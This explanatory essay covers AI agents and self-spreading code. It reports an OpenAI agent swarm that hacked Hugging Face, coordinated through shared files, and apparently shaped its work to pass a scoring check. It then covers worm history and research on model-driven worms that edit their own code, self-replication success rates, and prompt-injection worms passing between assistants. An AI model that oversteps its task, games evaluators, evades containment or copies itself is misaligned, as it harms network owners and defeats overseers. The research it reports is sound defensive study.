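During a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents described what was going on as hacking and then wrote, "We should not." If taken at face value, the remark is the kind of self-assessment Dennett has in mind. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, published that August, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues against taking it at face value.

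Newport describes what people call a rogue AI as a fairly simple program that prompts a model in a loop and carries out its answers. The prompt grows with every round, until it becomes too cluttered for the model to use well or too long for it to accept. The program can then hand a single step to a second loop, which starts with its own short prompt and returns only the result. Newport sees a "swarm" of agents as a way to keep prompts short and uncluttered.

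Newport also questions whether the agents' written reasoning explains what they did. These models write about a problem before answering it, and Newport cites studies in which they invented plausible reasoning that may have had nothing to do with how they reached the answer. In other research Newport cites, mentioning AI in a prompt made a model's output more likely to resemble science fiction about AI running amok, because the training data contained many such stories. The remark about hacking may therefore come from those stories and not reflect why the agent acted.

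The caution is sound, and it applies equally to reassuring text. If written reasoning can be unrelated to what a model does, neither an innocent-looking explanation nor a sinister one can show whether an agent is to blame. But Newport goes further and thinks it "more likely" that the model was rationalising after the fact, which doesn't follow from studies showing that models sometimes do so. Newport also explains that writing out its reasoning improves a model's answers because the model can store intermediate results in the text and use them later. If so, at least some of the text affects what the model produces next.

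On September 1, Newport added a correction about the swarm. The original essay gave the impression that OpenAI had started a few independent loops, each creating helpers in the usual way. Details published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, implied that there had been many hundreds of independent loops, each directing few helpers or none. Newport also said that the model was reportedly tuned for cooperation, so communication between the loops was perhaps to be expected.

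The correction doesn't change the description of a single agent, but it rules out tidy prompts as the explanation for this swarm. Nobody had arranged for these loops to work together, yet they left messages for one another in shared files and directory names. Newport had already called this the most unexpected part of the incident. Readers then argued in the comments over whether it was a new ability or a habit from training appearing in a new setting. Either way, a description of one loop wouldn't by itself lead anyone to expect this behavior.

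Newport considers it irresponsible to run such loops unsupervised with powerful tools and holds whoever does so at fault for the damage, so the argument does not excuse the company. For cybersecurity work, Newport would have a person converse with a model trained in hacking and decide what to do with each answer, which would end unattended operation. One reader objected that having a human approve every request doesn't scale, and that long-running agents can do things that supervised ones cannot.

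### Whether talk of goals adds anything

Another reader asked what was wrong with saying that the agents had goals, if this summarised much of their behaviour and gave testable predictions. This idea comes from Dennett. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes several ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature, as we would to a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as its maker intended, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to the system and ask what it would be rational to do given those.

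Dennett did not think a computer had to resemble a brain for this to work. *Intentional systems* (Coyne, 2023) quotes a 1971 passage in which he wrote that a computer's "beliefs and desires" give the same predictions as its store of information and the goals specified for it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as saying that some computers therefore "undeniably" are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts.

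That can sound as though the goals exist only in the mind of whoever finds them useful. Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts the view that having a belief is an internal matter of fact, like having a virus, with the view that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. His own position accepts part of each. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* describes Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone, but who would miss real patterns in our behaviour if they never saw us as having beliefs and desires.

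The intentional stance adds little when someone asks a model for a worm in a chat window. Assuming that the model's goal is to satisfy the request best predicts its output, and adding a wish to hurt the employer would not improve the prediction. The stance is more useful for an agent loose in a network, because anyone trying to stop it will do better to ask what it is after and what it has found out than to calculate its next word from billions of weights. But attributing a goal to the agent doesn't establish where the goal came from, since we can also say that Deep Blue "wants" to win even though its designers built it to do so.

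Newport's loop is consistent with all of this. The matchbox machine is a set of boxes and beads, and it is also a player that avoids losing. Thinking of it as a player helps anyone trying to beat it. To the extent that the two sides use "loop" and "goal" to describe the same behaviour, they disagree only about words, though the choice of words may affect whether the public blames the machine or the company.

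But Newport also predicts that chaining thousands of prompts together, like a long game of telephone, will almost certainly garble the intended goal. If this means that the agents lose track of the goal, some should stall, others should drift off task, and few should get round an obstacle and resume their work. If they are pursuing a goal, they should respond to a blocked route by looking for another way to the same result.

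The reader who defended talk of goals gave an example that could decide between these accounts. The agents seemed to "believe" that the program scoring their work would check how they had reached their answers, and much of what they did makes sense as an attempt to pass that check. Researchers could tell new agents that nobody will inspect their methods and see whether that behaviour stops. The goal account predicts that it largely will, while the comparison to a game of telephone gives no reason to expect that. The goal account better fits what is known of the July incident. Even a commenter who broadly sided with Newport granted that the agents were still working at their task. Newport's view is easier to defend if "garbled" means only that the goal they pursued was no longer the one OpenAI had in mind.

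Whether an agent's written reasoning contributes to its actions is also a factual question. Researchers can edit the reasoning partway through a task and see whether the next command changes. Another factual question is how well a goal that fits an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in new situations.

In the employee's case, the test would come when the agent has erased the company's last machine and finds the link to the hospital. If its behaviour so far fits the goal of hurting the company, it would be expected to stop there. If its behaviour fits the goal of erasing as many files as possible, it would be expected to cross. An agent that had merely lost track of its task might do either, or might go back and erase empty folders.

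## How a self-spreading program goes beyond its author's intent

A worm that contains no AI model has no goals to test. If its code can infect a machine at the far end of the link, it will reach the hospital, even if the employee wanted to hurt only the company, unless something in the code enforces that limit. People have been losing control of worms in this way for more than forty years without using AI.

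A self-spreading program can do things its author did not intend because its copies run without the author's supervision. Someone who runs an ordinary program can watch it and stop it, but a worm's author does not approve each infection or even learn of it. The copies often run on machines unlike any the author had in mind, and the author usually cannot recall them. An author can build in an off switch or a way to send new commands, but these work only on copies that can still receive the signal.

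Disconnecting the first machine doesn't stop a released worm, because the worm spreads through its victims' connections, including links to private networks that its author could not have reached directly. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, spread widely behind firewalls, the barriers between private networks and the internet. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) attributes this partly to the many firewalls that let email through untouched.

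### How quickly copies multiply

Suppose each infected machine infects R others on average. The first machine infects R machines, those infect R² between them, and generation n contains about R^n. With R = 2, the seventeenth generation has about 131,000 machines. With R = 0.9, the outbreak dies out after about ten infections. Each generation is larger than the last only if R is above 1, so a small increase in R can turn a small outbreak into a worldwide one.

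R depends on the worm's code, but also on how many machines have the weakness it exploits, how they are connected, and how soon somebody cleans them. The worm's author can only guess at most of this.

Growth at a constant rate cannot last, because more and more attempts hit machines that already have the worm. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let b be the number of victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Then

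di/dt = b i (1 − i)

The term b i is the rate at which infected machines find targets, and (1 − i) is the chance that a target is still clean. The result is an S-shaped curve, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, and estimated b at about 1.8 per hour. Their model assumes the worm picks targets at random and that nobody repairs any machines during the outbreak. Both assumptions are crude, but the curve fit the data reasonably well.

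If the worm starts on one of 100,000 vulnerable machines and b has the same value, it infects half of them after ln(99,999) / 1.8, or about 6.4, hours.

| Hours after release | Infected machines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 4 | 1,320 |
| 6 | 32,900 |
| 8 | 94,700 |
| 10 | 99,850 |

An author who had second thoughts after four hours would find the worm on little more than 1 percent of the machines, but four hours later it would be on nearly 95 percent.

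Slammer, a worm of January 2003, left no time for second thoughts. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. At that pace a single infection becomes 65,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm's own traffic soon clogged the networks and slowed it down, but it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. (The equation gives shorter doubling times for both worms, about 6 seconds and 23 minutes, but either way Slammer was more than 200 times faster.)

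The two formulas together give the response time needed to keep R below 1. If defenders clean or disconnect each machine D hours after infection, then R is about b times D early in the outbreak. They would have had to do this within about 33 minutes for Code Red, and in less than nine seconds for Slammer, which found about seven victims per machine per minute. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

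### Limits that leak

Some authors try to confine a worm to one network, one country or a range of dates. The limit must hold for every copy on every attempt. If a fraction p of attempts lands outside the intended network, the chance of at least one escape in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is more than 50 percent after 700 attempts and 99.995 percent after 10,000.

This assumes that every stray attempt reaches a vulnerable machine. If only one in a hundred does, the same near-certainty takes a million attempts. A machine infected with Slammer, a fast worm, made about 4,000 attempts per second on average, so it could make a million in about four minutes.

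A stricter limit adds little delay while the worm keeps doubling, because the number of attempts doubles too. If the limit fails a thousand times less often, the first escape comes only about ten doublings later, which is less than a minute and a half at Slammer's early pace.

Code Red's author programmed it to switch from infecting machines to attacking a target at midnight, Universal Time, according to CAIDA, an internet research group. But each copy relied on its machine's clock, and some of those clocks were wrong. These machines kept spreading the worm until August 1, when its code allowed it to spread everywhere again. By then people had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers, and Staniford and colleagues put b at only 0.7, although the code was the same.

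The limits an author sets can also work as intended. Code Red II, a worm unrelated to Code Red that exploited the same weakness, was programmed to stop on October 1 and did. Some worms spread less than their authors presumably wanted. The first version of Code Red never infected many machines because a faulty random-number generator made every copy work through the same lists of addresses. A corrected version appeared six days later and infected more than 359,000 machines in a day.

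### What authors wanted and what they got

Halstead and Righetti divide a worm's effects into those the attacker intended, side effects the attacker foresaw, and accidents that nobody foresaw. The division is useful because "unintended" can mean either of the last two, and people judge them differently. For example, if a bomber knows that bystanders are present, their deaths are a foreseen side effect, not an accident.

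The clearest accident comes from authors who meant no harm. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that two Xerox researchers built to borrow idle computers at night for useful work. The research centre had over 100 machines on one network. A worm consisted of segments on different machines, and if one segment stopped responding, the others found a replacement. As precautions, the researchers required a machine to accept a request before a worm could load onto it, and they left out the code needed to write to a disk so that a worm could not damage anyone's files.

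One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines dead. When anyone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. The researchers suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could still spread but no longer run properly. Some of the machines that might have had the worm were in locked rooms. The researchers used a built-in emergency signal to stop every copy, but this left 100 crashed computers around the building.

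That signal worked because all the copies were on a network the researchers controlled and could still respond to it. The researchers nevertheless called controlling a worm's growth the biggest problem in managing one. They also found that a worm could grow without any corrupted code. If a cable fault split a two-segment worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and start a replacement. Once someone repaired the cable, there were two worms instead of one. Each segment had followed its instructions correctly, using the information available on its own machine.

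In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, for which he was later convicted. It contained nothing designed to destroy files. Before installing itself on a machine, it checked whether another copy was already there, which should have kept the load small. But an administrator could have blocked it by faking a positive answer, so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, since a machine that the worm reached 70 times would have ended up with about ten extra copies. Administrators found new processes appearing faster than they could kill them, and restarted machines were overloaded again within minutes.

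The Morris worm and Slammer both did their damage by copying themselves. Slammer carried no malicious payload, yet airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington, also went down. Nobody has claimed authorship, and the code held few clues to a motive, so we don't know how far Slammer's effects departed from its author's intent.

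In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment, apparently to raise money for North Korea. Very few victims paid, and the attackers had no way of matching a payment to a particular computer. Halstead and Righetti put the economic damage at $1 billion to $4 billion and consider it a side effect that the attackers foresaw.

WannaCry is also a rare case of somebody stopping a worm on the open internet. Each copy checked whether a nonsense web address led to a live page and, if it did, left the machine's files alone. Marcus Hutchins, who had no connection to the worm, registered the address about seven hours into the attack, when some 230,000 machines had been infected. This halted most of the damage. Nobody outside the group knows why it included this check. It may have wanted a means of control or, as Hutchins suspects, the worm may have got out before it was finished.

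Even this switch did not stop every copy. Some firewalls and internet providers appear to have blocked the address, perhaps because it looked like part of the attack. Copies on those networks could not reach the page, so they kept encrypting files.

Without the kill switch, the outbreak could have been much larger. Halstead and Righetti calculate that at WannaCry's early pace, doubling every 1.2 hours, ten more hours would have brought it to 78 million machines if nobody had installed the available patch. They think the loss estimate this implies is too high, because defenders would have disconnected machines and the spread would have slowed as the worm ran out of new machines to infect. The cost also would not have risen in proportion to infections, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work.

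NotPetya followed a month later and is the closest real parallel to the employee's worm. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, and it spread within networks but not between them, which should have helped to contain it. But a company's network can cross national borders. The worm reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, much as the employee's worm reaches the hospital through a link the employee did not know about.

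About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but most of the financial losses seem to have occurred elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues, whose study Halstead and Righetti rely on, estimated the losses at $9.1 billion, excluding Ukrainian companies. Ukraine's finance minister estimated the country's loss at 0.5 percent of its annual output, or about $560 million, though Halstead and Righetti consider that figure unreliable.

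It is harder to tell whether Russia foresaw the damage abroad. The best evidence that the damage was accidental is that the worm also hit companies in Russia, which even an attacker who didn't care about foreigners would have wanted to spare. This is weaker evidence about the damage in western Europe or America, which Russia may have expected and accepted.

### The argument over good viruses

Fred Cohen, an early virus researcher, thought a well-meaning author could use self-copying programs to do good, even if such programs can do more harm than their authors intend. He suggested, for example, a virus that would compress the programs it infected to save disk space. *Are There Good Viruses?*, an undated web page, reports that Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus and had not yet had to pay.

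The best-known reply is *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), in which Bontchev, then at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, listed twelve objections. Some are technical. Viruses are hard to control, waste resources and often contain bugs, and people who don't want a good virus will struggle to tell it from a bad one and remove it. The others are ethical, legal and psychological. Bontchev did not reject the idea entirely, and tried to set out the conditions under which somebody could acceptably release such a program.

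Although all software has bugs, they are a stronger objection to a "good" virus than to an ordinary program because they are harder to fix. The maker of an ordinary program can send its customers a corrected version, but a virus's author doesn't know who has it, and a corrected copy would have to follow the faulty one from machine to machine.

In 2003, the Welchia worm used a serious flaw in Windows to break into computers and then repaired the flaw. eWeek treats it as the classic example of a good worm and concludes that such worms are a bad idea, because they "resemble their evil twins in many unpleasant ways". Welchia's search for machines to repair also flooded networks with traffic. If the author meant to improve security, as the repair suggests, the worm did so on many machines but still caused harm.

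*Are There Good Viruses?* says that most researchers hold that a program never needs to copy itself to do a useful job. This seems to me the decisive point against Welchia.

An ordinary software update could have closed the same flaw with the owners' consent and without the flood of traffic. The Xerox worms are a better example for Cohen's side. After the initial trouble they ran flawlessly, one of them for more than a month. But they ran on machines whose users had agreed to lend them, and a separate program monitored their size and could shut them down. Their success therefore supports the use of self-copying programs on machines under common control, but gives little support to a program that enters strangers' computers uninvited.

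The same objections apply to governments. The security company ESET uses the term "righteous malware" for code that a state or police force deploys for its own benefit and that harms the target. It proposes that officials check any plan to use such code against the list of objections to good viruses before going further.

Someone could ask a language model for a worm like Welchia in good faith, and a model that screened requests by their purpose might allow it. The history of well-intentioned worms is a reason to refuse, whatever the requester's motives.

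### If AI supplies the hardest part

Few people who want to release a worm can now build one that spreads far. Halstead and Righetti draw on a dataset of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Lone hackers released many of the early ones, until better email filters and regular software patches stopped them. The only worms in the dataset since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked a month or two earlier.

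Halstead and Righetti conclude that the bottleneck is an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. An elite one needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive remote control, and works on more than ten million machines. They ask how much the risk would rise if AI could supply such an exploit. In their scenario, access to AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop one in three months of full-time work. The scenario assumes by default that the model is open-weight and has no safeguards.

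They estimated the risk in two ways. First, they used a model that multiplies the chance that attackers can release a damaging worm by the chance that they are willing to, and then by the likely damage. It implied that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Second, they invited 33 cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the risk themselves. Of these, 21 responded in the first wave, in mid-2025, and 17 in the second, that winter.

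The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 percent if AI could supply the exploit, about 3.5 times the figure without that capability. The median superforecaster said 15 percent, a threefold increase. Both groups were answering a hypothetical question rather than forecasting what would happen in 2026. The sample was also very small, with only eight experts in the first wave, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. The two groups' agreement that the risk would rise several times over is more informative than either percentage.

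Respondents also considered two policies for reducing the risk. A company could keep its model private, train it to refuse such requests and guard against attempts to get round those refusals. Or it could give selected defenders an unrestricted version four months before releasing the model openly. The median respondent in both groups expected either policy to lower the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, while capable groups would get past them or steal the model. Others doubted that four months was long enough to repair so much software, or thought the eventual open release would undo much of the benefit.

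The survey's median respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030 or slightly later. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative. They cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their condition.

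Respondents commented that less skilled attackers are more likely to cause massive damage by accident because they target their attacks poorly. If AI gives such people a powerful exploit, the damage may go even further beyond what they intended. Halstead and Righetti add that AI could remove the kinds of mistakes that have held worms back. But a model that can correct those mistakes could also write working limits on where a worm spreads, if the attacker asks for them. Which effect is larger will depend partly on whether attackers care where their worms go.

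Halstead and Righetti's estimates cover only worms whose code stays the same after release, so they do not measure the risk from worms that use a model to learn and adapt to each machine. Earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, a researcher told Scientific American.

### An escaped program and an independent model

When a worm spreads where its author did not want it to go, the author has lost control of it, but this is not evidence that a model which wrote the worm acted independently. The same code written by a human programmer for the employee would have crossed to the hospital in the same way. Because the spread depends on the code and the network, it does not show whether the writer of the code did as asked.

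Suppose the employee had asked for a worm that stays inside the company, and the model had limited it to machines on the company's network. The limit works as requested, but the hospital shares that network, so the worm spreads there too. The employee has lost control of the worm, even though the model did only what it was asked to do. A mistake in the limit would be a defect, like the chainsaw's faulty brake, and would not show that the model acted independently.

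A model can also go beyond a request without causing wider damage. The employee might ask for a script that erases files on one machine, receive one that also copies itself, and run it on a computer with no network connection. The script never reaches the hospital, so anyone who judged the model by the damage would miss that it added a function the employee didn't request.

To find out what the model did, an investigator needs the request and the code, and ideally the model's other output. The request may make AI-written malware easier to judge than older worms. Researchers had to infer Slammer's purpose from a few hundred bytes of code, but an employee who asks a model for a worm has to describe it in words, and a company that runs the model may have kept them. If the employee used an open-weight model at home and deleted the conversation, the investigator may have only the worm, and will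 struggle to tell whether the employee never asked for a limit or asked for one that the model left out.

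## Worms that use a language model to choose their own attacks

An investigator can work out from an ordinary worm's code alone what it will do on any machine it reaches. The code is much less informative if the worm carries a language model that plans each break-in. Such a worm's code contains a goal, some tools and a way to query the model, and the worm plans its attack on a given machine only after examining that machine.

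The author's intent therefore covers less of what such a worm does. Whoever wrote WannaCry may have misjudged many of its effects, but they chose the one weakness it exploited. The author of a model-driven worm chooses a goal and may have a general idea of the methods, but doesn't know which weakness the worm will use on a particular machine or what it will try if that fails. Defense is also harder, because patching one flaw, which protected a computer from WannaCry, may not keep out a worm that can look for others.

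### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built and tested a worm of this kind in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026. They released it onto an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They had given every machine at least one weakness of a kind that real attackers exploit, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. In each of 15 trials, the worm ran for seven days without human help.

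On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and left working copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8 percent of the network. The copies also copied themselves, reaching about five generations in a typical run and seven at most.

The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, which doesn't match its other figures. The worm took over 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70.0 percent. The published percentage seems to have been calculated from the average of 31.3 weaknesses that the worm correctly identified, since 23.1 is 73.8 percent of 31.3. This error does not affect the count of copies.

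Individual attacks failed more often than these totals suggest. The model identified the weakness in 82 percent of attempts, but it gained full control of the machine in only 44 percent of its attempts at exploitation. Most of those failures came from faulty code rather than a bad plan. Once in control, the model installed a copy of the worm 88 percent of the time, using tools the researchers had written because it made too many mistakes without them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, gives a success rate of about 37 percent for a complete attack, calculated by multiplying a similar set of rates.

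The worm made up for this by trying again. When one copy failed to get into a machine, others attacked it later, often with a different approach. If each attempt had an independent 37 percent chance of success, five attempts would be enough to get into about 90 percent of machines (1 − 0.63⁵). But the worm missed more than a third of the network in a week, which suggests that some machines were much harder for it to get into than others.

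The worm was also slow. It needed hundreds of queries to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. WannaCry spread far faster, so defenders would have more time to respond to a worm like this one. That time would shrink as hardware and models improve.

The researchers set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. While running, the worm used published descriptions of the flaws to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This bears on intent, because a worm's author could release it before anyone had discovered a flaw that it later uses.

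The worm also changed its own code several times after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. Guan and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on any safeguard inside an infected machine, and enforced all containment from outside. They also checked directly which machines the worm had taken over rather than trusting its logs. A limit in an ordinary worm may fail, but the code stays as its author wrote it, whereas a model that can edit the worm's code can remove the limit.

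### Nobody to refuse the next query

CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that polls four commercial models, would stop working properly if all four companies refused its queries. The worm that Guan and colleagues built instead uses an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The worm can install the model on machines it takes over that have a suitable graphics processor. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to the stronger ones.

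No company sees the worm's queries or can refuse them, as with any open-weight model running on somebody else's hardware. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such work, but whoever runs it can remove that training. If defenders disconnect one infected machine, the others redirect their queries and continue.

Two parts of the experiment support this account. The researchers had too few graphics processors to run the full design many times, so in the week-long runs all the copies queried a shared pool of models that the researchers maintained. In a separate test of whether the worm could install the model on a captured machine and start a copy there, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). The shared pool may have made the spread look somewhat faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with one machine.

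In their published answers to common questions, Guan and colleagues call the safety controls of AI companies "structurally irrelevant" to stopping the worm. That is true once the worm has been released, but a developer decides earlier whether to publish the model at all. Network owners can also still disconnect machines or divide a network into parts that cannot reach each other. The test network had no such divisions, and Guan and colleagues expect that even basic ones would greatly limit the worm.

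Running on stolen hardware also changes whom an attacker has reason to attack. Tailoring an attack to one target used to take an expert's time, so attackers saved it for valuable victims. This worm tailors every attack and does its computing on its victims' machines, so the attacker has no reason to be selective and may end up hitting many people who have nothing to do with the attack's purpose.

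### Models under orders to copy themselves

A worm that relies on its own model has to copy that model from machine to machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested this step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They prompted an agent to break into a named server, obtain its login details and set up a working copy of a language model there. The server ran a web application that they had built with one easily exploited weakness and no defences. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered queries.

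| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
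| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The rise within each family is steep. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4, and newer models have come out since, so current models can probably do more than the table shows.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring skill, but not for predicting what happens when someone makes such a request. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate drops from 33 percent to 15 and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 percent to 7. But the refusals were erratic, with Qwen3.5-122B refusing in 62 percent of runs against one target, never against another, and 78 percent of the time in the last round of tests.

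The word "self-replicate" fits only the Qwen models. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 percent is the rate at which Claude installed another company's model, which is good evidence that it could carry out the task.

In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the chain continued from there to Finland and India, exploiting a different weakness at each step. Each copy received the original prompt along with the model. The researchers ended the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes. They had prepared the target machines and arranged for each copy to find the next one.

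"Autonomously" in the paper's title means that the model replicated without help, not that it began copying itself without being told to. Air and colleagues distinguish the capability to replicate from the propensity to do it, and they tested only the capability. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the capability it measured rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

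The models sometimes chose methods that nobody had suggested to reach the goal in the prompt. In a minority of runs, the agent downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine.

### Messages that spread between assistants

Morris II, an older kind of "AI worm", spread as text between AI email assistants and didn't take over machines. Researchers demonstrated it in 2024 and named it after the worm of 1988. When an assistant used an infected message to draft a reply, it repeated the text in the reply, and the recipient's assistant could then do the same.

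*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to agents that keep files and memories between tasks. An agent that reads a hostile message may save part of it, read it again later and pass it on to other agents in a shared channel. In controlled tests, such text passed between three different agent products without any human action after the first message. The agents used only permissions their owners had given them, and the attacker did not break into any machine.

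Morris II and its successors spread through deceptive messages that cause the victims' own AI assistants to pass them on. The worm that Guan and colleagues built instead uses the attacker's own model to break into the victims' machines. One way to stop hostile messages is to improve the assistants, for example by preventing an agent that has just read a stranger's text from taking risky actions. Zha and Wang propose a defence along these lines, but it would not work against a worm whose model the attacker controls.

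Spreading through messages also weakens an author's control over a worm, because agents summarise and paraphrase what they read, whereas ordinary code usually copies exactly. Zha and Wang had to look for text that would keep its effect after rewording. If a worm's author adds a limit to the message, such as leaving certain people alone, an agent that summarises it might drop the limit and keep the rest.

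### Television boxes and the October warning

Most machines have no powerful graphics processor, which restricts where a worm can install its model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 12, 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether cheap household devices could host a model instead. They warned that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

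*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how one of Google's open models ran, slowly, when split across 15 television boxes bought for about $55 each. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

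Zhou and Freeman also tested the full cycle of copying on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model, was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models small enough to run on household devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

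Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. Much of this is fair. The simulated devices accepted connections without a password, so the result is an upper bound, as Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. But in the Palisade study, Qwen models did break in and copy themselves. Kurtzer's point about agency applies to all these experiments if he meant that people supplied the goal.

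Even a successful worm of this type would be slow and weak. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly television boxes, included more than two million of them at its peak. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Palisade used two such chips to run its largest Qwen model, so such a network would have enough power to run about 20 copies, before any loss from splitting the model among devices. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) notes that the 40-chip estimate is rough because it rests on one type of device and one past network.

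Such a worm would be hard to get rid of, because owners seldom check a television box for malware and a few surviving copies could start the spread again. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the report's advice to make such worms harder to spread but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

The malware that researchers have caught so far relies less on its models. CLOSEDQUORUM chooses from a fixed menu that doesn't include spreading to another machine. Guan and colleagues' worm has never run outside their laboratory. Still, Google's and Cisco Talos' findings show that attackers are already willing to let a model make decisions while their malware runs. Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat in Anthropic's report less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*.

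### How far the sceptics are right

Every machine in the Toronto experiment had a weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. A worm on a real network would have to find the few vulnerable machines among many secure ones while defenders tried to remove it, which could be enough to make the outbreak die out. Guan and colleagues reply that most real attacks rely on the kinds of weakness they planted, and that they set out to test whether a model could work out attacks for itself. Their results are convincing evidence that a model can do so, but a poor guide to how far the worm would spread in an ordinary company.

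The size of the models is another obstacle. Slammer was a few hundred bytes, while the largest model in Palisade's tests is about 119 gigabytes, hundreds of millions of times as large. Sending it takes about 16 minutes over an office connection of one gigabit per second and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert, Watkins, who thinks something as powerful as Claude Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need.

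That is probably right about the most powerful models, but a worm does not need one. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one graphics processor, succeeded more often than a model over four times its size. But Air and colleagues concede that few servers on the open internet have the right chips, and they think finding ones that are also vulnerable is likely to be the main bottleneck.

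Large transfers should also be conspicuous. Air and colleagues answer that such transfers are routine in companies that work with AI. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while a typical company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. Their answer is weaker for homes and ordinary offices. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's researchers think the traffic helps defenders, since internet providers could notice large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate. The Toronto worm, however, sends its model only to machines that can run it, and the rest exchange text, which produces much less traffic. The prototype did not try to hide this traffic, and it left other traces that a monitoring system could recognise.

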